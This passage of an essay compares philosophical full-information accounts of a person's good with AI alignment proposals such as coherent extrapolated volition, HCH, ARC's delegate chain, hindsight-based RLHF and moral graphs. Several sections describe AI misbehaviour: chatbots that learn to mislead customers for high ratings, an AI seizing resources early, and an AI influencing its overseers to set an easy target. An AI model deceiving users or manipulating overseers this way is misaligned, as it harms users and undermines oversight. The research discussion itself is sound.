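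The accounts can disagree at the fourth step. Suppose the patient is terrified of needles because of one bad injection in childhood, and home treatment would mean inserting them herself. If the terror would fade under Brandt's procedure, it is irrational on his account, and a person with only rational desires would not choose the clinic because of it. Patient-Plus may also have lost the terror, but she knows the actual patient still has it and may want the clinic for her for that reason. Railton's version gives more usable advice here, because the patient has to live with the treatment as she is.

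When the formula is applied this way, the rater sets aside her own preferences and estimates what Patient-Plus would advise. Better information helps her do this, but even complete information would not guarantee the right answer, because she might still care more about the patient's safety than the patient does, and so want the clinic for her. However much the rater knew, the developer would have to tell her to judge by the patient's concerns. If Railton is right that third parties are usually worse judges of a person's interests than the person herself, raters start at a disadvantage. They also seldom find out how a patient fared after following the answer they preferred.

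Many different patients may type the same question, and Railton expects people's interests to be alike only as far as their characters and situations are. If Patient-Plus would advise home treatment for half of those patients and the clinic for the other half, neither answer is better for "the patient". Under the formula, it would then be better to ask first about the patient's home, work and support, but neither A nor B includes such questions.

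One might try to approximate Patient-Plus by teaching the actual patient about dialysis for a month and then asking her. Railton warns that giving someone the information and abilities she needs to judge her interests may alter her psychology, and so change what one was trying to measure. Merely reflecting on a preference tends to affect it. He compares this to the way instruments disturb what they measure. He recommends caution about claims that ignore such disturbance, but does not think it is sufficient reason to doubt that people have objective interests.

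The procedure also assumes that Patient-Plus would have reasonably definite wishes. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for someone, but he gives two reasons to expect definite answers otherwise. First, people can often say how a small change in belief would change what they want, and many small changes might add up to full information. Second, people tend to want more similar things as their beliefs become more similar. He concedes that each argument depends on a "big 'if'", such as the assumption that the order in which someone learns things makes no difference in the end. Velleman, Loeb, Connie Rosati and Sobel have objected to the idea of a fully informed standpoint.

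### Other people's good

Suppose home treatment would be best for the patient, but her husband would have to give up his job to help. Their advisers settle what is good for each of them, but not what the couple ought to do. For this reason, Railton describes his formula as an account of *non-moral* goodness and gives a separate account of moral rightness. Roughly, an action is morally right if it would be rational to approve of it from a social point of view, with full and vivid information and equal weight given to everyone affected.

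This requires a way of comparing one person's interests with another's. Railton's test is to imagine being each person and ask whether it would matter more to me to get what the patient wants if I were the patient, or what the husband wants if I were the husband. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly definite and similar answers, and admits that this is a rather strong assumption. He also sees no guarantee that what is rational for one person will be rational from the social point of view. Sidgwick likewise allows in a footnote that someone's sacrifice of his own good might bring greater good to others, and says that whether such a sacrifice is reasonable is one of the deepest questions in ethics.

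Full information need not make anyone kinder either, as Gabriel noted. Railton accepts that some people's objective interests may include things that others find repulsive. He prefers to call a cruel desire morally bad, because he thinks it may be wishful thinking to insist that satisfying it could never be good for the cruel person. Harsanyi wanted to add up everyone's true preferences but left out antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism, envy and malice. That exclusion is a moral decision that does not follow from full information. Rawls gives principles of justice priority, so they limit which plans of life are acceptable. To avoid arguing in a circle, he derives those principles using only a "thin" theory of the good, on which rational people want such things as liberty, income and self-respect whatever else they want.

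Even if a developer could replace every rater's choice with the one she would make if fully informed, he would still have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose 60 fully informed people prefer one answer to a question about immigration and 40 prefer the other. More information can't settle the disagreement, and the developer still doesn't know whether the majority should prevail, whether strong preferences should count for more, or whether some preferences should not count at all.

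### Correcting people by their own concerns

The main attraction of full-information accounts is that they allow for mistakes about one's own good without imposing someone else's idea of it. Lonnie is wrong about the milk, but what makes him wrong is connected to his own desire to feel better. Railton, quoted in Sobel's *How to be a Subjectivist* (2017), writes that what is valuable for a person must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. He calls a view that denies this "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". An AI system that pursued a patient's health against everything she would want for herself, even on full reflection, would have an alienated aim in this sense.

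People also tend to accept this sort of correction. According to Railton, someone vividly convinced that she would not want to pursue a goal if she knew all the facts would probably feel that this counted against pursuing it. He grants that logic may not require her to feel this way, but the feeling gives the correction an influence over her that a stranger's disapproval would lack.

Whether the account leaves people's concerns intact depends on how one idealises. Sobel distinguishes procedural from substantive idealisation. A substantive idealisation requires a person to want what is worth wanting, which brings in an outside standard. A procedural one requires only, for example, that her preferences be coherent or rest on accurate forecasts, and it does not rule out any option in advance. The procedure must also plausibly bring out what she really cares about, because giving authority to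 the desires she has on Tuesdays, or while on heroin, would not rule out any option in advance either. Sobel thinks that accurate information does bring this out. If a man reaches for a glass of petrol and tonic because he believes it is gin and tonic, his desire for the glass does not express a taste for petrol.

Sobel compares the method to a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers might have people clean their palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They don't need a view on which flavour should win, because the precautions only help people taste each flavour as it is. Sobel uses the comparison to answer David Enoch, who asks why someone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. If the reply works, a developer could likewise set the conditions of idealisation without first deciding between home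 and clinic.

The comparison is strongest for matters of mere taste, where Sobel is most confident. If someone likes chocolate better than vanilla and knows what both are like, it is hard to see what else could make vanilla the better choice for her. Whether to spend treatment hours among fellow patients or at home is fairly close to a matter of taste, so there is a strong case for letting the patient's informed liking decide it. Sobel accepts that his view looks less plausible for people who coherently want something pointless or destructive, such as Rawls's imagined man who wants to count blades of grass. Suppose a patient would refuse dialysis altogether to keep her mornings free, and Patient-Plus, knowing everything, would want this for her too. On Railton's formula, refusing is then good for her, and anyone who disagrees has to appeal to something other than her informed wishes.

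## Proposals that extend human reflection

The fully informed adviser that philosophers describe is hypothetical, so a developer who wants an AI system to follow her advice has to specify how the system should work out what she would say. Since 2004, AI safety researchers have proposed several procedures for this, mostly for systems far more capable than a chatbot, whose actions could affect how everyone lives. A list of values written today would build today's moral mistakes into such a system, so the researchers tried to make it follow the conclusions people would reach after much more thinking than anyone has yet done. This approach is called indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

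### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is box A and his "volition" is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

Most people would happily hand Fred box B. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, it is much harder to say how he would want a powerful AI to be programmed. He would need years of education first, and he might design different systems depending on how those years went. But some of his present wishes are already relevant. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

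Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should extrapolate in this way for the whole of humankind. It would predict what people would want under four improvements:

- They "knew more". This covers plain facts, such as which box holds the diamond.
- They "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
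- They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of his volition.
- They had "grown up farther together". The AI should model people as they influence one another, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell and because company can make people kinder.

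The third improvement goes beyond full information. Fred might still hate Steve after learning every fact about him, and even after the repeated exposure to those facts that Brandt proposes. Yudkowsky would correct the hatred by appealing to Fred's own wishes about what sort of person to be. The AI would still have to decide which of Fred's conflicting wishes has authority over the other.

Such predictions can go wrong, and Yudkowsky uses three terms, which he calls ad hoc, to describe how. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best prediction is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a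 medium distance, the wish would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and at a long distance the person would find it incomprehensible.

The dialysis rater who thinks that home patients get no training is a short distance from changing her mind, because a leaflet could correct her. If instead she would come to value the company of fellow patients above her freedom, but only after years of reflection, the distance is medium. If she would reach this view in half of her possible futures and the opposite view in the other half, there is also a lot of spread.

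The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent" means in the name. The agreement has to be strong, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI should not start filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

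Yudkowsky revised part of this within the essay. He had been describing both a world that people might like to live in and a starting procedure for finding out what they want, but the procedure was the real purpose. People's extrapolated wishes could replace the whole procedure, and he came to think that requiring broad compromise might make that too difficult. He therefore moved the rules about agreement out of the essential design, and said that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. The later Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as an aim only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated target.

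He defends the proposal largely by pointing to problems with the alternatives. People once accepted slavery as normal, and some practice common today may look as bad to later generations. Programmers who wrote down a few moral principles would make their own errors permanent and leave out most of what people care about. They would also be deciding for everyone, with no special right to do so. Under his proposal, if people would on reflection reject being governed by their extrapolated wishes, the AI should replace itself or stop.

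But somebody still has to write the starting procedure. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers, or might converge. He replies that the first version need not be perfect, only good enough to work out how people would want to improve it. This works for errors that the first version can detect. If, however, it gives too much weight to people's wish to be more forceful, the people it extrapolates may approve of that weighting and leave it in place.

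Yudkowsky's advice for everyday life shows how much he is asking people to trust an AI. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's real will. Humans extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of running other people's lives. Yudkowsky holds that different precautions apply to an AI, which is reasonable only if it extrapolates much more reliably than we do. People could check its short-distance extrapolations by asking Fred, but not its long-distance ones, because by definition Fred wouldn't understand the answer.

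### A person with an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would do "something complicated" to get from a person's brain to his volition. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano, who later led the work on simulated robots that developed RLHF, tried to specify exactly what the AI would do. He wanted a precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any caveats. He did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

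The definition has four parts:

1. A person. Researchers collect brain-imaging data from someone. The definition then picks out the mathematical model of a brain that an exhaustive search would find to explain the data.
2. An environment. The modelled person can use a computer with no limits on its speed or memory.
3. Deliberation. He thinks for as long as he likes about what should happen in the world. He can run any program, including simulations of other people who help him.
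4. An output. In the end he specifies a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The AI's goal is to do well by that rule.

The procedure only defines the goal, so nobody has to carry out the search or run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). No computer could count these primes, but the definition is exact, and mathematicians can estimate n very closely without counting.

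The AI would have to estimate the person's conclusions in a similar way. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world w as

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

and would have the AI choose the action a that makes E[U(w) | do(a)] as large as possible. This expression is the average utility of the worlds that might follow from a, weighted by their probabilities. The AI's uncertainty about where reflection would lead can go into the same average.

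Suppose an AI has to advise a dialysis patient. It assigns a 70% chance to the deliberator giving home treatment 10 points and the clinic 6, and a 30% chance to him giving them 0 and 8. Home treatment then averages 7 points and the clinic 6.6. A trial month at home, which the patient can end at any time, would get 8 points in the first case and 7 in the second. It averages 7.7, so the AI recommends the trial. An AI that is unsure what the deliberator would favour often has a reason to keep options open, as long as it expects the deliberator to value them.

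**Strange conditions.** Christiano announced the idea in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and readers there raised most of the important objections. One imagined kidnapping Christiano, shutting him in a box and telling him that he would spend the rest of his life deciding whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years he might be resentful or mentally ill, and he might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would not have to live in a bare box. Among the first things he would build are an extremely pleasant place to work and a community of copies of himself or simulations of others to work with.

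That deals with boredom and loneliness but makes the situation even less like ordinary life. Christiano pointed out that anyone who found an apparently infinite computer would realise that he was hypothetical, and might then change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. One reader worried that the deliberators might decide that selfishness is justified and direct the AI to benefit them instead of real people. Early choices about the environment could also change the person's character and so his later choices. He might put off the problem forever because he could have any pleasure he liked. A reader also thought that organising a productive society of simulated people while keeping anyone's values from drifting was far too hard for one person.

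Even choosing what to simulate involves moral judgement. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes its author as less charitable and less clear-thinking when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But being able to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about others who suffer, so there is also a reason to keep it. Over centuries of simulated thought, a small choice like this could make a large difference. If the deliberator's conclusions are only evidence of what is good, researchers could run the model with and without hunger and trust the conclusions that both versions share. If the conclusions define what is good, researchers have to choose one version in advance, and they can't call that choice wrong because of the conclusions it produces.

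The AI can't run the deliberation, so it has to predict its outcome by reasoning about it. Christiano argued that people can already do this to some extent. We are fairly sure that the deliberator would not end up in favour of torturing people, and an AI that reasons as well as we do should reach the same conclusion.

A reader replied with a variation in which the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan and an instruction to search all possible scans for the one that matches. A cryptographic hash is a short code that is easy to compute from data but infeasible to turn back into the data. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we would still expect him to oppose torture, because we know where the hash came from. But an AI that had only the formal definition would have to recover the scan from the hash before it could learn anything about him. So even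 if people can draw a conclusion about U, that does not guarantee that the AI can.

Christiano answered that the AI could use the understanding people already have of one another, or ask them. The reader doubted that the AI would know what to ask, since nobody could define torture formally. This part of the objection is weaker than it was in 2012, because language models can now discuss torture well without a formal definition. Predicting what someone would conclude after centuries, on subjects nobody has thought about yet, is still a separate problem.

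The AI might also seize resources before it has worked out much about its goal, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them, and discover only later that the deliberator would have been appalled. One participant replied that an AI clever enough to see why it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That seems plausible for an AI that understands people early on, but the definition doesn't ensure that it will understand them before it learns how to gain power.

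In Christiano's version, the process can output a single number instead of a full set of values, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. The deliberators could simulate the AI and set the number based on its behaviour, which would give them detailed control over it.

It would also give the AI some control over the deliberators. If the number they choose depends on what they see the AI do, the AI partly determines that number through its behaviour, even though the deliberators exist only in a definition. It might then look for behaviour that leads them to set an easy target. One reader thought at first that this was a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole. Another replied that the deliberation should start with no input from the AI, and that the deliberators should no more run a copy of it than they would any other dangerous AI. Christiano expected them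 to let the AI in eventually, once they were capable enough, because that is how they would control it. The deliberators therefore have to solve much of the AI safety problem themselves before they can safely use their main means of control.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano later described a way to extend someone's thinking without having them live for centuries in a strange place. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in 2016, a man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that gives exactly the answers he would give if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", a name that is recursive, like the process. Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

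Suppose Hugh has an hour to decide between answer A (the clinic) and answer B (home) for the dialysis patient. He might ask one copy how the treatments compare medically, another what the evenings after a clinic session are like, and a third how home treatment affects a marriage. Each copy has an hour as well and can put narrower questions to copies of his own. If everyone consults five copies and there are four levels below Hugh, the number of people involved is

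1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781.

At an hour each, that makes 781 person-hours, or about 20 working weeks of 40 hours. The copies at the bottom, who have nobody to consult, do 625 of those hours, or 80%. A fifth level would bring the total to 3,906 person-hours.

Much of the strangeness of the 2012 proposal disappears, since an hour at a desk is unlikely to change anyone's character. But no copy learns more than he can take in during that hour, and Hugh sees only the five answers he gets back. If a good decision depends on an understanding that takes years to build, hour-long pieces of work may not be able to replace it. The copies also share Hugh's blind spots. If he has never been on dialysis and underestimates how well patients adapt to it, the same is true of the other 780. Christiano's hope applied only to a human who is "suitably prudent and wise".

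The full version of HCH has no bottom level, so its definition may have many solutions, some of them weird, as a reader called cousin_it pointed out in the comments. For example, if Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him, any answer fits the definition, because each copy passes on the next copy's answer. Limiting the process to four further levels solves this, because the copies at the bottom have to answer unaided.

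Prediction is an easier problem here than in the 2012 proposal. In one variant, an AI predicts what a person would say after consulting the AI's own predictions. Christiano distinguishes this from asking the AI to predict the whole of HCH at once, and expects the variant to give worse answers but be easier to build. A developer could also check its predictions, which nobody could do for a simulated person who had been thinking for centuries. The developer could give a real person one of the questions, let her consult the AI for an hour and compare her answer with the prediction.

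In a second variant, the AI searches for the output that a person would rate most highly after consulting the same kind of system. An answer can earn a high rating by being persuasive, so the problem of influence returns. Christiano saw a related tension in HCH generally. The more guarded the human is about what to accept, the more likely the system is to reflect the human's interests, but the less capable it becomes. Christiano did not know whether a prudent human could make the system both capable and likely to reflect their interests. Experiments test more practical forms of this help by having AI systems debate or criticise answers in front of human judges.

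### ARC's chain of delegates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. The report is mainly about getting an AI to reveal what it knows, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault when a camera may be misleading. An appendix discusses how developers could use honest answers to guide a powerful AI. It assumes that the AI can truthfully answer only clear questions that people understand, such as whether someone will have food tomorrow. "How good are the consequences of this action?" would be far too hard.

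ARC's solution was to ask people to judge only the near future and to leave larger questions to their successors. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a woman's door tonight. It describes the versions of her that could exist tomorrow, such as one who is safe and has eaten and another who has missed a meal. She chooses the version she would most trust to make further decisions, or someone else if she thinks that person would decide more wisely. Her choice is the first delegate. The AI then predicts whom the first delegate would choose as the second, and so on through a very long chain. Later delegates have had time to learn things she can't yet understand, so they can have sensible opinions about the distant future. The AI picks the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

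Christiano later gave two reasons for moving away from his 2012 definition. The main one was that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition of its goal. The new version relies on predictions that a capable AI should find easier, about people it can observe and about futures that any power-seeking AI would have to think about anyway. The second, lesser reason was that hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach conclusions that were bad, or at least different from ours. The new delegates would live in the real world with an AI protecting them. Ideally they would be indistinguishable from the people who will actually exist, so none of them would suspect that they were hypothetical and had been given the job of defining an AI's values.

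A long chain gives errors many chances to enter. If each handover had a 0.1% chance of introducing a mistake that nobody later corrected, a chain of 1,000 handovers would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding such a mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this risk as essentially inevitable, because in ordinary life too, people's choices affect who they will become, and they rely on their later selves to reach good conclusions. People in the chain can also be cautious in the same way as they are now, by changing slowly. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because in ordinary life no powerful system acts in the meantime on a prediction of where the chain will end.

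In ARC's proposal, the AI needs to know only that distant delegates will want to be alive, safe and able to influence events; it does not have to predict their opinions in any detail. It can protect people and acquire resources for them, then wait until they have worked out what to do. ARC acknowledges that this depends on some large assumptions, including that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI carries out complex plans to gain influence, and that people who are still making up their minds are content for AI systems mostly to wait. The dialysis patient has to start treatment soon, so the AI could not wait and would have to fall back on her current views.

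A separate appendix deals with subtle manipulation. Someone might watch a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later devote her life to making paperclips without noticing that anything had gone wrong. ARC's proposal, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement worked, is for the AI to consider the many other advertisements she might have watched that would have seemed just as good to her beforehand. In almost all of those futures she would think a world of paperclips was bad, so the AI should discount the one future in which she likes it.

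This averaging can go wrong when the healthy case is unusual. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in any air that differs from the Earth's. If the AI imagined many possible atmospheres, it would find that people go mad in nearly all of them and might treat sanity as the aberration. ARC proposes preferring the conditions most like those humans are adapted to. This is sensible, but it builds into the procedure a judgement about which conditions are good for thinking.

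The AI might find it easier to make future people easy to please than to serve them well. ARC would prevent this by separating the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. The AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants of one future easy to please if someone from a different possible future is the judge, though that judge may not want what the inhabitants want. Christiano has also admitted that a selfish delegate might realise the AI made a mistake years ago but keep quiet, because she would never have existed if the AI had acted differently.

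ARC presented the definition as an illustration that was neither fully precise nor necessarily desirable. A reply from ARC's side in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* goes further, saying that this kind of alignment is no substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect and what they value, and that the AI should give them the time and safety to do so. In 2012, Christiano had hoped to define the result of reflection precisely enough for an AI to aim at it straight away. By the time of ARC's reply, most of the reflection was supposed to take place among real people.

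### Reflection in developers' documents

Developers' published rules for chatbots use a much smaller version of the idea. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should consider, among other things, whether users would endorse their reliance on it if they reflected. Claude can simply write code for someone who does not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills may need a different kind of help. In Yudkowsky's terms this is a short-distance extrapolation, because the user can correct a wrong guess in her next message. It affects how Claude helps her but does not replace her requests with a theory of what she would ultimately want.

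The same document also appeals to reflection on a larger scale, expressing the hope that Claude's ethics will stay grounded in values and forms of growth that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would endorse. However, it offers no procedure for working out what these are, and it generally gives human oversight of AI priority over Claude's own ethical judgement. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's equivalent document, work mainly by ranking instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. They tell the model to consider the intention behind an instruction, not just its literal wording, which is closer to what Gabriel calls expressed intentions than to informed preferences.

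## Proposals that ask people after they have seen or lived the outcome

A developer can wait until people know how things turned out and ask them then, instead of predicting where years of reflection would lead. John Stuart Mill defended a similar test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others. To compare two pleasures, he proposed asking people who have experienced both, whom he called competent judges. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. He considered their verdict final.

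For home and clinic dialysis, the competent judges would be patients who have had both. They are an unrepresentative sample, because some will have switched when the first treatment did not suit them. A patient who was happy at the clinic for ten years had no reason to try home dialysis, so the sample would leave that patient out.

Mill also had to explain why some people who have known the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones. He answered that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones by then. That may be true of many of them, but it means experience can disqualify someone as a judge as well as qualify them, and somebody has to decide which it has done in each case.

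### Rating advice once the outcome is known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of asking people afterwards into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary RLHF, a rater who scores a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how useful the advice will be. The AI's words influence that guess, so training can reward the AI for raising false hopes.

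Liang and colleagues define two quantities to make this precise. Both are based on the user's utility, which is the sum of how well things go for her after the conversation, judged by her own preferences, with later moments counting for less.

- Foresight value is the utility expected under the user's own beliefs at the end of the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the utility expected under a separate world model, a program that predicts what will happen and that developers can shield from what the AI told the user.

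Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and is looking at a 4K one. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the shop's chatbot falsely tells her that the set is 8K and she is 90% sure it is right, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and the value is 0, so training on foresight favours the lie. The world model instead uses the television's actual resolution. After the lie she buys the set and gets −1, and after the truth she still gets 0, so training on hindsight favours the truth.

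The chatbot's words still affect the hindsight value, but only through what the customer does. Making her more hopeful does not raise that value unless it leads her to a better purchase.

Liang and colleagues add that an inaccurate world model doesn't bring back the incentive to mislead, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. But the mistakes can still do harm. If a world model underestimated how much home dialysis tires the husbands who help with it, training would push the chatbot to steer patients towards home treatment, and the raters would never see the husbands' exhaustion.

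A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the share of its weight that a reward keeps with each step into the future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the most anyone can get in total is 10. Stopping after 10 steps could then be off by 3.1, and stopping after 50 by less than 0.05. A longer simulation therefore brings a rater's comparison closer to what she would say if she saw everything, provided that she judges what she sees by the right preferences and errs only at random. That proviso is easier to accept for televisions than for treatments that last for years.

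### Televisions, restaurants and online courses

The experiments used open models from Meta. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B served as the chatbots. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, predicted the outcomes and judged the service, so the training involved no human raters. In each comparison, the simulated customer dealt with two shops and picked the one that served it better. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 test cases.

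In the shopping setting, the customer chose among three products of one type, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features but the customer had to ask about them. The restaurant and course-advice settings worked in the same way, with features such as fresh pasta or a certificate. Liang and colleagues scored the true utility of each choice as follows:

- a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid;
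- an unsuitable item scores −1;
- no purchase scores 0.

A customer who pays $400 for a suitable item when $300 would have sufficed therefore scores 0.75. Overpaying cannot take the score below 0, so an item that meets the requirement counts as better than nothing, however overpriced it is.

When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and true utility averaged −0.71. Since only unsuitable purchases score below 0, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that failed their requirement, yet almost all were highly satisfied with the service. Training on hindsight gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model predicted the outcomes instead of the large one. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction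 and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each one shopping task with a fixed requirement. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the item.

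| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two groups were about equally satisfied at first, so it was almost impossible to tell from their immediate ratings which chatbot had misled them. This is good evidence that people misjudge advice when they can't check the facts behind it. But the participants spent about five minutes on the task and no money of their own, and they were told what to want. The study doesn't show how hindsight works when the outcome is hard to describe or people disagree about whether it was good.

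The test of the simulated judge was also easy. In a separate study, the judge agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of agreeing in all ten.

Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A had them and cost $950, model B had them and cost $770, and the shop's data did not specify the racks on model C. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended A as the only suitable one. The customer bought it and, on the formula above, scored 770/950, or about 0.81. In the usual version of the method, called partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the item he chose, so he had no reason to complain. Raters who see only part of what happened also cause problems in ordinary RLHF. A second version,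 oracle hindsight, gives the customer full information, so hiding B no longer earns a good rating. Full information is easy to provide in a simulated shop, but a dialysis patient who chose the clinic will never find out how her years at home would have gone, and Sidgwick's definition of her good requires that comparison.

Both definitions hold the person's preferences fixed and vary only their beliefs about what will happen. Raters therefore learn the consequences of a choice, but not what it is like to live with them. A simulation could inform the healthy rater that a patient on home dialysis kept her job and that her husband slept badly. The rater would still have to imagine that life, and healthy people are poor at imagining how dialysis patients feel. The method also doesn't account for transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about.

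### Which values people call wiser

Another approach is to collect what people with different experiences have learned about how to choose. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to voting on values because a vote favours the typical view. People's values often improve as they face new situations, and a vote would throw away what the most experienced have learned. Their alternative is the moral graph, which they build in four steps:

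1. A chatbot interviews a participant about a question that somebody might put to an AI, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices she has made herself and what she paid attention to.
2. The chatbot writes a values card, which lists what she attends to when she chooses. It leaves out merely practical criteria. When someone picks a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, for example, it matters that the place is open, but only the wish for an intimate setting expresses a value.
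3. Participants compare two cards for the same situation and say which is wiser.
4. Each comparison links a card to a wiser one, and together the links form the graph.

Roughly, one value is wiser than another in a situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something the old one left out. For example, a new dialysis patient might think only about what could go wrong with the machine. After a year, she might ask whether a treatment is safe enough and leaves her the parts of the day she cares about. The new value still covers safety, so she no longer needs the old one.

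This is close to Mill's test, because someone who has moved from one value to the other has known both. But the people comparing the values need not have made the move themselves. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes them as judging whether someone becomes wiser by following one value over another. People can therefore learn from others' experience, but only if they can recognise what those others learned as an improvement. Healthy participants might fail to do so if, for example, they see a patient's contentment with clinic life as mere resignation.

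Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, though the organisers had not decided in advance who the experts were. The process avoids the objection to giving experienced raters extra weight, because everyone's comparison counts and experienced people have to convince the rest.

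I think the 89% is weak evidence of good results, since people can find a procedure fair even when its results are poor. The rise of experienced people's values is more interesting, but it could have more than one cause. Someone who has faced a decision may describe it more vividly, and their card may win comparisons because it is vivid. The chatbot's wording may also help some cards more than others.

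Klingefjord and colleagues also did not train a model on the graph in the trial, leaving that for future work. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the same OpenAI-funded trial, says developers could use the graph to train models. Some of the team later sought money on Manifund, a funding website, to produce a fine-tuned model, an open dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. *Full-Stack Alignment* builds on the moral graph and proposes using richer descriptions of people's values to align institutions as well as AI systems. *Constructive Alignment* calls that larger proposal mostly descriptive, because it says what a coherent system would look like but not how to train one.

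### Asking again two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to find out what people think of an AI's advice after using it in their own lives. Simulated customers and interviews both leave this out. When a conversation is about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE prompts the user to rate the answer. Later it checks for an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. For example, a hotel confirmation might match a conversation about a trip. BITE then shows the user the original exchange and prompts them to rate it again.

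Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and obtained both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Homework and assignments made up 69% of the recorded interactions.

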